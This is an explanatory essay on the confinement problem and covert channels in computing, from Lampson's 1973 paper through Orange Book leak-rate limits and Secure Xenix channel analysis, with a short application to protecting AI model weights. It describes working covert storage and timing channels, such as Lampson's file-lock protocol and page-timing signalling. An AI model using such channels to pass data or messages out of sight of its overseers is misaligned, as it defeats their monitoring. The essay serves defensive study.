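# The confinement problem and limits on covert channel bandwidth, from time-sharing systems to AI model weights

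## The confinement problem as posed in 1973

The confinement problem is how to run a program on secret data without letting it transmit the data to anyone but its caller. It arose with the time-sharing systems of the 1960s and 1970s, in which one large computer ran programs for many users at once and kept their files on shared disks. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, named the problem in a three-page paper in October 1973. Engineers have since faced it in military computers and cloud data centres, and now face it in the machines that hold the weights of large AI models. Stopping every leak on shared hardware has proved very hard, so much of the work has gone into slowing leaks. Whether a slow leak is harmless or ruinous depends on how large the secret is and how long the leak runs.

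*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) starts with a customer who wants to run someone else's program, called the service, on private data. For example, a firm might run its payroll through a program that a software house wrote and will not let anyone inspect. The protection systems of the time could already keep the service from accessing any file the firm had not given it, but the service could still harm the firm in two ways. It could do the job badly, in which case the firm would have the wrong answers as evidence and could claim restitution. Or it could do the job perfectly and secretly pass the payroll to the service's owner, which the firm would usually never discover. Jonathan Millen, who studied such leaks at the MITRE Corporation, made a similar point decades later in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. He noted that the original data is still in place after the theft,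 so the theft may go unnoticed.

Lampson wanted to confine any program, without assuming that its author was honest. A confined program might stop working, or the system might trap it if it tried to escape, but it must not leak data.

### Seven leaks

Lampson numbers his examples from 0 to 6, and the early ones are obvious once stated. A service with its own memory can store the customer's data and give it to its owner the next time the owner calls the service (0). It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory (1), or to a temporary file that the owner is allowed to read, if the owner checks often enough to find the file before it is deleted (2). It can also send the data to the owner's program through the operating system's ordinary message facility (3).

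Leak 4 is the bill. The service can encode data in the amount it bills, and its owner must get a copy. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes stronger measures. If the owner pays for the computing resources the service uses, the service can also encode data in the amount of machine time it consumes, which the owner can read from the charge. Making the customer pay for resources prevents this second leak.

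In leak 5, a dishonest service needs little more than the ability to open and close a file. Some operating systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it, and a program that tries to open a file already in use gets an error. The file can therefore serve as a shared true/false variable, where open means true and closed means false. One program sets the variable by opening or closing the file. The other checks it by trying to open the file. If it gets an error, the value is true. If it succeeds, the value is false, and it closes the file again.

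The service needs only permission to read three files that its owner can write. Lampson names them *data*, *sendclock* and *receiveclock*. With all three closed at the start, one bit crosses like this:

1. The service opens *data* to send a 1, or leaves it closed to send a 0. Then it opens *sendclock*.
2. The owner's program, which has been trying *sendclock* over and over, finds it open. It tests *data*, records the bit and opens *receiveclock*.
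3. The service finds *receiveclock* open and closes *sendclock*.
4. The owner's program finds *sendclock* closed and closes *receiveclock*.
5. The service finds *receiveclock* closed and starts on the next bit.

The two clock files synchronise the programs, so that the owner's program neither misses a bit nor reads one twice. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, describes the same arrangement in general terms, with one variable for the data and one in each direction for synchronisation. Neither program has to write anything into the files. The service only opens files that it is allowed to read, and each step passes an ordinary permission check.

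Leak 6 uses no files. The service varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it makes the system fetch pages of memory from disk (its paging rate). This speeds up or slows down the whole machine a little, and another program running at the same time can measure the change. Other users' work adds noise, but Lampson points out that, according to information theory, some encoding will still get the data through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has any effect on the system's performance.

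Around 1976, Bob Mullen of Honeywell showed that this leak could carry readable text between programs on the time-sharing system Multics. His colleague T. H. Van Vleck, who also worked on Multics, recalls on the Multicians website that he had told Mullen such signals were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later, Mullen showed him two programs running on a large Multics machine at MIT under average load. The second program printed whatever was typed into the first, a few seconds later and at the speed of a teletype, with an occasional X where it had lost its place. To send a signal, the first program either read or did not read certain pages of a public library file. The second then read the same pages and timed the reads, since a page already in memory arrives sooner than a page from disk. Mullen had used a primitive code and had not tried to make the channel fast. Van Vleck concluded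 that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel.

### Lampson's classes and rules

Lampson sorts the leaks into three classes. A storage channel is anything kept by the supervisor (the core of the operating system) that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Leaks 0 to 3 and the file locks are storage channels. A legitimate channel is an output that the service has to produce anyway, such as the bill. Lampson uses "covert" only for channels that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on the system's load.

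Lampson's rules first require that the service keep no memory from one call to the next, which prevents leak 0. The simplest rule after that is total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program. Total isolation is sufficient, but he calls it quite impractical. The supervisor is also a program, so an isolated service could not even open a file. The file locks show that a weaker ban would let data out through calls that look innocent. A program also calls the supervisor implicitly whenever it does input or output, touches a page that is on disk or uses up its slice of processor time, and leak 6 depends on these calls.

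The transitivity rule is less strict. A confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program or if the same confinement applies to it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, which works for both the customer and the owner, so the customer must trust it not to leak the data or help any confined program leak it.

Leaks 5 and 6 both work even on a supervisor whose designers meant no harm, so the designers have to find every channel through the supervisor and block each one. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His case that a trustworthy supervisor is possible depends on the weakest step in the paper, his openly stated assumption that his own examples cover the full range of channels.

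Lampson thought fairly simple techniques were enough to block storage channels once the designers had identified the storage involved. For instance, the supervisor can close the file-lock leak by making a copy whenever someone tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading. The confined program continues reading from the copy, and the write goes through without an error that could convey information.

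Legitimate and covert channels need a different principle, which Lampson calls masking: the caller must determine everything that the confined program puts into them. For the bill, this means that the customer works out the amount and the service's owner may accept it or refuse the job. Lampson noted that industrial purchase orders work this way, with the vendor publishing a price formula and the buyer filling in the figure. For system load, the customer specifies how the service should appear from outside, and the supervisor has to make the service's actual behaviour match, a duty Lampson calls enforcement. The supervisor may have to slow the program down or add spurious disk reads so that an observer sees the same pattern whatever the data.

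Enforcement can take a great deal of machine time. Lampson ends his rules by noting, in a single sentence, that a customer who will accept some leakage can have the capacity of the covert channels bounded instead, which takes less. This makes confinement a matter of degree rather than all or nothing, and the customer has to decide how many bits per second are tolerable. Lampson did not suggest a figure or a way of arriving at one. The US Department of Defense supplied figures ten years later, in the criteria known as the Orange Book.

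### How "covert channel" came to include storage

The Orange Book also standardised much of the vocabulary. The defence establishment was concerned with multilevel systems, which are computers that hold data of several classifications and serve users with different clearances. On these systems, a Trojan horse plays the role of Lampson's service. The Orange Book's *Glossary* defines a Trojan horse as a program with an apparently or actually useful function that also contains hidden functions, which exploit the legitimate authority of whoever runs it. For example, an officer with a secret clearance might run a text editor that also signals the contents of secret files to a program that an uncleared user has left running.

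The designers countered this with the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that enforces the security policy. Lampson's trusted supervisor is a clear precursor. Everything in the TCB must work correctly for the policy to hold, while everything outside it may be hostile. A small TCB is therefore easier to defend than a large one.

The *Glossary* defines a covert channel as any communication channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the security policy. This is much wider than Lampson's use of the term. It includes covert storage channels, in which one process writes some stored state, directly or indirectly, and another reads it, and covert timing channels, in which one process varies its use of a resource such as processor time and so changes the response time that another process observes. The file locks, which Lampson had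 classed as storage channels, are covert channels under this definition. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999) that researchers had come to treat legitimate channels as information hiding instead, where the two parties may talk to each other but only about certain things. Lampson's term "legitimate channel" remains useful for an output that has to leave the system and can carry extra information, such as a bill or an AI model's answer.

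The distinction between storage and timing channels is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gligor sees no fundamental difference in theory and keeps the distinction in his guide only for consistency with the Orange Book. In Lampson's file-lock example, if the owner's program tested *data* at agreed clock times instead of watching *sendclock*, the storage channel would become a timing channel, with the same file carrying the same bits. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, trace the objection to John Wray, who argued that channels can have aspects of both. The distinction still matters in practice because the defences differ. A designer can close a storage channel by changing what programs can observe, but a timing channel lasts as long as programs share hardware and can measure how long operations take.

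People outside the field often asked whether anyone had ever used a covert channel in a real attack. According to Millen, a spy would need a Trojan horse on the right machine and a cooperating receiver running alongside it. The Trojan horse would have to find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long time, and the whole operation would have to avoid setting off an alarm in the audit records. The question had no public answer for years, until Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, told a workshop that real attacks had occurred but refused to elaborate.

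### Lipner's reply

Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation took up Lampson's problem two years after the original paper. Lipner, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), saw that the armed forces already had machinery for a large part of it. In a system with mandatory access rules, every file carries a classification and every program runs at a level, and users cannot waive the rules. A program may read only what lies at or below its own level. Under the companion rule, the star property, it may write only at or above its own level. Suppose the customer's data is secret. The service then runs at the secret level, everything it writes is secret or higher, and an owner without a secret clearance cannot read any of it. Leaks 1, 2 and 3 all fail, without anyone having to inspect the service. (An owner who does hold the clearance is another matter, unless the system also separates customers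 from one another.)

All this depends on the designers having assigned a classification to everything that can store a bit. The rules allow a secret-level service to read an unclassified file and its unclassified owner to write to it, so the star property doesn't stop the file-lock leak unless the lock itself counts as an object. Lipner thought that identifying all the objects was difficult but feasible, according to the summary in Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*.

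Lipner had offered another rule, the high-water mark, as an equally good way to close storage channels. Under that rule, any new object takes the classification of the most secret thing its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an informal working paper from MIT, showed that this rule left a channel open. A program can send a 10-bit number by creating that many objects, at most 1,023. If a less classified program can count them, it receives the number, however secret the objects are. Saltzer believed that the star property avoided this problem and proposed calling it the "confinement property", a name that the Orange Book's glossary also records. But the star property also left channels open when designers applied it to real systems. Millen recalls having just proved that an experimental kernel satisfied the full set of mandatory rules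 when its designer explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota.

Lipner worried most about timing. He proposed virtual time, in which each program sees a clock that depends only on its own activity. The clock would not show that a page took longer to arrive because another program was busy, so the receiver in Mullen's demonstration would have nothing to measure. Crowell and colleagues explain that this is hard to arrange because a given function would have to take the same apparent time whatever other programs were doing, on a machine designed for programs to share its parts. Users at terminals also have their own sense of real time, which no operating system can alter.

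Closing covert channels also reduces performance. Van Vleck explained that to close just one, through demand for the processor, the scheduler would have to reserve time slots for the higher levels in advance. It would then have to leave the processor idle when they did not need it, because lending the spare time to a lower level would reveal that it was spare. Hook (2007), in *Confinement*, quotes Lipner's conclusion that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little effect on efficiency, whereas closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lipner added that closing it might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources.

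Forty years later, the performance penalty appears less uniform. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes Deterland, a hypervisor (a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer) built along the lines of Lipner's idea. Each virtual machine gets an artificial clock that advances with the number of instructions it has executed, and the hypervisor holds back all input and output until the end of a fixed interval. In some configurations, the overhead was below 10 percent for heavy computation and for work that tolerates delay. Interactive work had higher overhead. Deterland does not close the channel to an outside observer, who can use a real clock to time each batch of output. It limits how fast information can leak to that observer, and the operator sets the limit by trading it against speed. Lampson had proposed this kind of limit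 as a less demanding alternative to closing the channel. A customer who adopts it has to know what a given rate means for a given secret.

### Capacity and the time to leak a secret

Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a sender can get data through a channel without error. The older literature says "bandwidth", which Gligor calls an abuse of terminology, since engineers measure bandwidth proper in hertz. Noise lowers capacity, because the sender has to spend some of the bits on error correction, but noise alone does not bring it to zero. Working out the capacity of a real channel takes some mathematics and a good deal of measurement. Once a designer has the figure, the rest is division:

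time to leak = size of the secret ÷ rate of the leak

Millen's example is a 512-bit encryption key. At one bit per second, the key would leak in about eight and a half minutes, while a one-megabyte file would take 93 days. If the designers slowed the channel a thousandfold, the key would take six days to leak and the file about 250 years. Judging whether a rate is safe therefore requires knowing the size of the secret and how long it has to stay secret. The key might be safe at the slower rate if its owner changes it every day.

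The size used in the division should be the size after compression, since the sender will not waste capacity on redundant data. The rate has to cover every channel the sender can use. Gligor warns that a sender and receiver can use several in parallel, so a limit on each one separately may badly understate the total. Dividing by the full capacity gives the shortest time in which an attacker could expect to finish, though real attackers will usually be slower.

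*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's customer and service but supposes that both the service and its owner can reason about what to send. Such a service does not need to leak the whole record. If the record shows whether somebody has a particular diagnosis, or is likely to default on a loan, one bit may do most of the harm, and no practical reduction in capacity prevents the service from sending one bit. In that case a bound on leakage still holds but protects almost nothing. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the older reasoning still applies unchanged when the harm is spread over many bits of the data.

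Lampson's problem arises again with model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. The weights stay in the AI chips' memory while the model serves users, as *CloakLM* (2026) describes, and the system that computes with them must keep sending answers to the outside. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but they are very large, and small fragments are presumably of little use to a thief. Limiting the rate of a leak is therefore a more suitable protection for weights than for an encryption key.

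## The Orange Book's limits on leak rates

The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in August 1983, which soon became known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. It set out a scale for how far a buyer could trust a computer system with classified data, and the National Computer Security Center used it to grade commercial products. In December 1985 the department adopted the criteria, with a few changes, as a standard for its own systems. The Orange Book gave numerical limits on leak rates, which Lampson had not done, but people who worked with it later disagreed about whether developers had to meet them.

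### What each class required

The scale has four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. The classes above D are C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1, each more demanding than the last.

In a C1 or C2 system, users decide who may read their files. A Trojan horse running on a user's behalf has the same power, so it can copy a secret file to a place where the thief can read it. Gligor concludes that covert channels are irrelevant to such access rules, because ordinary file operations can already leak the data. Covert channels start to matter at B1, where the system enforces classifications that users cannot waive. The B1 criteria do not restrict them, although Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, thought that a B1 system would probably have many.

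The requirements begin at B2. The developer must search thoroughly for storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each one by measurement or engineering estimate. The TCB must be able to record the events that a program could use to send data through a storage channel. The developer's documents must give the results of the search, the trade-offs of restricting the channels, and the rate of every known storage channel whose use the audit log would not record. If the developer has slowed any channels down, the test results must show how well this worked.

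B3 extends the search and the measurements to timing channels. It also requires a monitor that alerts the security administrator when suspicious events accumulate. The auditing rule stays the same, so a developer has to find and measure timing channels but need not provide a way to record their use. Recording it may be impractical in some cases, and Gligor gives examples involving hardware that several processors share.

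An A1 system has the same features as a B3 system, but the developer has to support the design with mathematics. The developer must write a formal model of the security policy and a formal specification of the TCB, and use formal methods to analyse covert channels, though informal methods are still enough for identifying timing channels. The developer must also justify leaving any known channel in the system. Proctor and Neumann point out that requiring formal methods at A1 implies that the informal methods acceptable at B2 and B3 may miss some channels. Formal methods, however, tend to miss timing channels.

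At every class, the auditing rule requires only that the system be able to audit, not that anyone turn auditing on. Gligor admits that this makes auditing less of a deterrent.

### The three figures

The figures come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a short section of the Orange Book intended to show developers what counts as a "high" leak rate. A slow channel is less of a threat than a fast one, but the techniques for slowing a channel often slow the system for its legitimate users as well.

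Any channel faster than 100 bits per second counts as high-bandwidth. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the department thought a system should not be called secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device normally printed it. Millen identifies the device as the ASR-33 teletype, which had nearly disappeared by 1999, when he wrote.

The Orange Book describes channels slower than 1 bit per second as acceptable "in most application environments". Every multilevel system has some slow channels built deep into its design, and removing them could be very expensive. The Department of Defense did not calculate what an attacker could do with one bit per second, or describe the environments it had in mind.

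The last figure is the threshold for auditing. Wherever possible, the TCB should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. The department accepted that some systems could not eliminate every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still perform acceptably. Auditing these channels would let administrators detect a serious leak and deal with it, without slowing the system. This reasoning supports auditing but doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.1 rather than 0.5 or 0.01. Auditing was the department's main answer to channels between 1 and 100 bits per second, which are neither "high" nor acceptable.

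The department kept all three figures when it revised the book in 1985. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the two editions, lists no change to the guideline on covert channels. The revision did put new numbers in the next guideline, on classification labels, which now recommended that systems support at least 16 levels and 64 categories.

### Whether developers had to meet the figures

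Proctor and Neumann describe the limits as binding. They write that a B2 design must avoid all storage channels faster than 1 bit per second, and that the system must be able to audit those faster than 0.1 bits per second. Millen, by contrast, first writes that the Center had evaluation requirements on leak rates, then corrects himself: "there were never any requirements, just guidelines".

The wording of the Orange Book supports Millen. The requirements for B2, B3 and A1 use "shall" but contain no rate. They only refer the reader to the guideline, where the verb is "should" and the advice on auditing applies "wherever possible". The guideline also allows for systems that keep channels of 1 bit per second or more for performance, which a binding limit would have ruled out. Millen's remark doesn't apply, however, to searching for channels, measuring them and providing the means to audit them,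 which were real requirements.

Gligor reaches the same conclusion in the Center's 1993 manual. He places the limits outside the scope of the criteria and leaves them to the accreditor, the official who approves a system for use at a particular site. The Center evaluated a product before anyone knew where it would run, while the accreditor knew what data the system would hold and who would have access.

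Developers may still have felt bound by the figures, since the Center both published the advice and awarded the ratings. According to Gligor's manual, the Center's policy on leak rates could change, and readers should ask for the current version. Evaluators may therefore have applied a stricter policy than the printed one, which could explain why Proctor and Neumann, both experienced researchers, described the figures as rules.

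### Two secrets and four rates

Gligor acknowledges in his manual that the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second "are not justified based on any specific policy". He could find only two considerations behind the guideline, and neither depends on what the secret is. The first is that closing channels may reduce performance, and 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments. The second is that 100 bits per second is about as fast as an old terminal ran or a person could type.

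Gligor gives two examples to show why this matters. In the first, a system processes classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 picture elements of 8 bits each, or about 2.1 million bits, and an application may use up to 10,000 images. The system has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the Orange Book calls high. Leaking one image takes about 200 seconds, so a thief can get up to 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the collection. Stealing many more would take so long that an administrator reading the audit logs afterwards would very likely notice. Gligor calls the threat negligible and concludes that even a channel of 10,000 bits per second or more could go unaudited in this case.

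In the second example, a system generates a new 64-bit encryption key for each login session, which lasts about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, for which the Orange Book does not require auditing, leaks a key in 640 seconds, or less than 11 minutes. The thief can then use the key for the rest of the session. The leak is also so short that an audit might miss it. Gligor instead proposes a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes almost nine hours to leak.

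The same division gives the time to leak each secret at each of the rates in these examples and at the guideline's limit of 1 bit per second:

| Secret | 10,000 bits/s | 1 bit/s | 0.1 bits/s | 0.002 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit key | 6 milliseconds | 64 seconds | 11 minutes | 9 hours |
| One satellite image | 3.5 minutes | 24 days | 8 months | 33 years |
| 10,000 satellite images | 24 days | 660 years | 6,600 years | 330,000 years |

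Gligor's satellite example rests on the unstated assumption that a thief needs a large share of the images. A thief who wants one particular image can get it in under four minutes if the Trojan horse can find it. Even 18 of the 10,000 images would be usable, so Gligor's argument suits model weights better than images. He does note that information about the source of the images may be more highly classified, and that only trusted software may be fit to handle it.

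The limit in the key example is also too generous. At 0.002 bits per second, nearly 58 of the 64 bits leak within eight hours, and the thief can find the rest by trying fewer than a hundred combinations. Even after four hours, only about 40 billion combinations remain, which a modern computer can search quickly. Dividing the size of such a small secret by the leak rate therefore overstates the protection. To keep the leak down to 8 bits per session, the limit would have to be about 0.0003 bits per second. If the thief has recorded the encrypted traffic, the key is still valuable after the session ends.

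The acceptable rate also depends on who could receive the data. Gligor thinks that 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable in a B2 system that holds only Secret and Top Secret data, as long as nothing can leak below the Secret level. The same rate might be unacceptable in an A1 system with a wider range of classifications. Some channels are also hard to use at their top speed. Programs that signal through the processor's scheduler could reach 5 to 300 bits per second on a fast workstation of the early 1990s, but background activity and a lack of control over the scheduler make this difficult.

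For these reasons, Gligor argues that nobody can choose the right limit while designing or evaluating a product. He recommends that developers build in delays that administrators can adjust for their own site. The delays also have to change when the operating system moves to different hardware, because a covert channel is usually faster on a faster machine.

### The objection to slow leaks

Proctor and Neumann, of the research institute SRI International, thought that most installations should not accept covert channels, however slow. In a paper based on work for the US Air Force, they argued that slowing a channel only makes malicious users wait longer for their answers than legitimate users do, so compromise is "postponed but not prevented".

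They give two examples, both well below the Orange Book's figures. In the first, a channel carries one bit of data per second but is so noisy that only a millionth of a bit is usable information. A malicious user who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question will have it in just under twelve days. In the second, a channel carries a thousandth of a bit per second, and each bit has a 25 percent chance of being wrong. The user receives the answer about every 17 minutes, believes whichever version arrives more often, and can be 99 percent sure after around five hours.

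Proctor and Neumann also questioned why developers accepted such channels. Developers may have believed that a spy who had to wait days for a simple answer would turn to bribery or blackmail instead. They may also have assumed that a channel too hard for them to eliminate must be too hard for a thief to exploit, an idea Proctor and Neumann considered so obviously false that nobody ever stated it openly. They suspected that the Orange Book's figure of 1 bit per second was merely a concession to the fact that no one could build a multilevel system without leaks.

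Some installations can tolerate covert channels, however fast they are. If every user has clearance for all the data, a covert channel gives a malicious user nothing new. The same is largely true if experts have checked every program on the system for Trojan horses, but this is so expensive that it suits only small systems whose software rarely changes.

The rate does matter in two other cases. The first is tactical military data, which may lose its classification quickly. A slow channel is tolerable if the data is no longer secret by the time it gets out. But if one yes-or-no answer is enough to do the damage, this works only if the answer stays classified for just a split second or every channel is extremely slow. The second case is an installation that can put a price on all its secrets. It can tolerate a channel that would cost a thief more to exploit than the data is worth. Proctor and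 Neumann thought it foolish, and perhaps illegal, to price national security data in this way.

Their exception for tactical data rests on the same reasoning as Gligor's example of the key, in which a limit protects a secret that expires before it can leak. But they have no equivalent of his satellite example, in which the secret is safe because it is so large. Their typical secret is a single important fact that stays classified for years, and no practical limit protects that. Schroeder de Witt later made a similar argument about one-bit secrets. Neither argument applies to a secret that is useless until a thief has nearly all of it.

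The main argument for tolerating leaks has always been the cost of reducing them. The Orange Book cites the large potential expense of slowing channels that are part of a system's basic design, and Gligor describes how closing them can waste memory and processing power. A system that permanently divides its memory between classification levels will leave some of it unused while other levels run short. A multiprocessor machine that closes its timing channels by running only one level at a time may have to leave all but one processor idle.

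Proctor and Neumann agreed that multilevel systems without covert channels were "grossly impractical" at the time. They blamed the sharing of processors between levels and proposed giving each level its own. According to Millen, nobody had built such a system by 1999. With this design, a buyer could avoid covert channels by paying for more hardware and accepting some loss of efficiency. Much of the disagreement was over whether protecting the secrets justified the added expense and inefficiency.

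### Evidence of real attacks

There was very little public evidence about actual attacks to inform this debate. The main evidence is still Robert Morris's confirmation at a workshop that they had happened. According to Millen's 1999 account, he said only "Yes".

Morris was in a position to know, and Millen knew who he was quoting. The National Computer Security Center (1987) lists both men as members of the working group that adapted the Orange Book to networks. But Millen's account gives no date, victim, type of channel or, most importantly, rate. It is fair evidence that someone has used a covert channel against a real target, but it cannot show whether any spy has used a channel slower than 1 bit per second, and the Orange Book's figures depend on that.

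### What replaced the figures

By the end of the 1990s, the figure of 100 bits per second was out of date. Millen observed that channels in shared hardware, such as the bus that carries data between parts of a computer, could run at thousands of bits per second and were almost unavoidable.

The Orange Book's successor is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Version 2.3 (2005) has seven levels of assurance and requires a covert channel analysis only at levels 5 to 7, with a more demanding form at levels 6 and 7. *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update*, a plan from June 2005, removed the analysis as a separate requirement. Evaluators would instead consider covert channels in their general search for vulnerabilities, and only for products that control the flow of information. This was one of many changes in a revision that aimed to cut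 redundant work and activities that added little assurance.

The Common Criteria (2022) still include limits on covert channels, which they call "illicit information flows", as optional components of a product's security specification. One component requires the product to limit the capacity of these flows, another to eliminate some of them as well, and a third to eliminate them all. A fourth requires the product to monitor any flow that exceeds a given capacity. Each specification sets its own figures for these capacities, so one might allow 1 bit per second and another a million. The International Organization for Standardization published the most recent edition of this part of the standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026.

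The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security measures for federal agencies and other organisations, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Its control SC-31 requires an organisation to identify the parts of its system that could serve as covert channels and to estimate the maximum rate of those channels. This is close to what the Orange Book required at B2, although the organisation can choose whether to cover storage channels, timing channels or both.

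Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists optional additions to SC-31. One calls for testing some of the channels to find out which a thief could exploit. Another calls for reducing the maximum rate to "organization-defined values", so NIST does not set a figure either. The accompanying guidance recommends the analysis for multilevel systems and for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks.

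Most organisations never have to choose a value. NIST groups its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, the standard sets that agencies start from. CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows that the control is in none of them, so even a high-baseline system has a covert channel analysis only if its owner adds one. An owner who also wants to cap the leak rate has to work out the limit from the size and lifetime of the secrets, much as Gligor advised in 1993.

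## Finding and measuring covert channels in Secure Xenix

In the 1980s, IBM's Federal Sector Division developed Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix-like operating system Xenix, for evaluation at class B2 of the Orange Book, the lowest class that required a covert channel analysis. Several people who worked on the system published their methods and timings, which show in unusual detail how a covert channel analysis proceeds. Gligor took many of the examples in his manual from Secure Xenix. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) lists how long the system's individual operations took.

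Programs on such a system use files, memory and other resources through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. A storage channel therefore needs a variable inside the TCB, a system call that lets the sender change it, and a system call that lets the receiver detect the change. The search must find every such combination.

The developers of Multics searched for covert channels by brainstorming. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984) describes sealing several experts in a room, where each proposed ways to misuse the system's mechanisms and the others explained "how stupid the ideas are". The group then researched the listed ideas. The results of this method depend heavily on who is in the room. Gligor's manual rejects undocumented, ad hoc searches at B2 because evaluators cannot repeat them on test cases of their own choosing.

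### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) introduced a search method that other people could check. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. An R in a cell means the operation reads the attribute, and an M means it modifies the attribute. The analyst can fill in the table from source code, a formal specification or even an English description, where words such as "if" and "checks" indicate an R, and "set" and "replace" indicate an M.

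Kemmerer's example is a small imaginary system in which programs open files for reading and lock them for writing. Part of his table looks like this, with indirect reads in brackets:

| Attribute of a file | Open for reading | Lock for writing | Unlock | Ask whether locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is locked | R | R, M | R, M | R |
| Which program locked it | (R) | (R), M | R | (R) |
| Which programs have it open | R, M | R | (R) | (R) |

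The analyst finds indirect reads by tracing how one operation affects what another reads. Checking whether a file is locked directly reads only the lock. But locking succeeds only if nobody has the file open, so the state of the lock can reveal whether somebody does. The analyst adds an R for this indirect read and repeats the process until no new entries appear.

The bottom row contains a version of Lampson's file-lock channel. A Trojan horse running at the secret level opens an unclassified file to send a 1, or leaves it closed to send a 0. An unclassified program then tries to lock the file. In Kemmerer's system, a failed lock does nothing and returns no error, so the program has to check whether the file is locked. If it isn't, the bit was a 1. An analyst who had recorded only direct reads might have missed this channel.

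Next, the analyst goes through the rows that contain both an R and an M. Some are harmless because the two programs are allowed to communicate anyway, the sender and receiver can only be the same program, or the receiver would learn nothing useful. For the rest, the analyst has to work out how the sender and receiver could start the exchange and stay synchronized. Kemmerer admits that this takes imagination and insight, and that his method raises confidence in the search but does not guarantee that it finds every channel.

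Millen recalls that people preferred the matrix to the alternatives because they could use it with only a summary of the system's commands, though he did not recommend this. Gligor shows why by comparing a matrix for three variables, drawn up from the Xenix reference manuals, with the results of an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. The manuals failed to reveal about half of the relevant system calls for one variable and a third for another. Even for the calls that the manuals did reveal, the automated analysis added more than half of the R and M entries. B2 required searching only the manuals and the design specification, but Gligor recommended searching the source code as well.

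### Tracing information through the code

Information-flow analysis works on the statements of a program or specification. The statement "a := b" moves information from b to a. The statement "if v = 1 then w := b else w := c" also moves information from v to w, since anyone who sees w may be able to tell which branch the program took. For each flow, the analysis generates a formula stating that the destination's classification must be at least as high as the source's. A theorem prover then tries to prove the formulas, and any it cannot prove may point to a covert channel.

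The method finds every flow in the text it analyses, but it also raises many false alarms. On SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, 68 formulas could not be proved, and only 14 of them pointed to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a program of about 20 lines, and 116 were false. This happens because many variables inside an operating system have no fixed classification. In Secure Xenix, for instance, one system call changes and reads a message queue's variable, which looks like a leak if the caller's level can vary. But the call first checks the caller's clearance, so the leak cannot happen.

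Gligor and his colleagues avoided most of these false alarms by applying the security rules only after they knew which classified objects each flow connected. Doing this by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) describes a tool that automated most of the work. It translates the system's C code into a list of flows, joins them into paths that start and end at system calls, and checks each path against the security policy. For each suspicious path, it reports the variable, the two system calls and the conditions under which the information would flow.

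They also proposed extending the tool to timing channels. The branches of an "if" statement usually take different times to run, so a sender that can change the variable in the condition can change how long the receiver's call takes. Kemmerer had required the sender and receiver to have access to a clock and to the same resource. Gligor and He showed that only the receiver needs a clock and that the sender can work through a third program. For example, the sender can use up a resource that another program needs, which changes when the receiver gets its turn on the processor.

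### Noninterference

A different approach, noninterference, was introduced by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982 and is based on what a user can observe. One user does not interfere with another if the second user would see exactly the same outputs had the first never typed anything. More precisely, the definition compares two runs from the same starting state. One run uses a sequence of inputs that ends with an input from the second user, and the other uses the same sequence with all of the first user's inputs deleted. The first user is noninterfering if, for every possible sequence, the second user's final output is the same in both runs. A multilevel system should have this property whenever the first user's level is not at or below the second's.

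Nobody can test every sequence, so Goguen and Meseguer later proved a theorem that lets an analyst check one step at a time. The analyst assigns a level to each variable in the system's state and then proves three things about a user at a given level:

- Variables above the user's level never affect the variables that the user may see.
- Everything the system returns to the user depends only on variables that the user may see.
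- Inputs from higher levels never change those variables.

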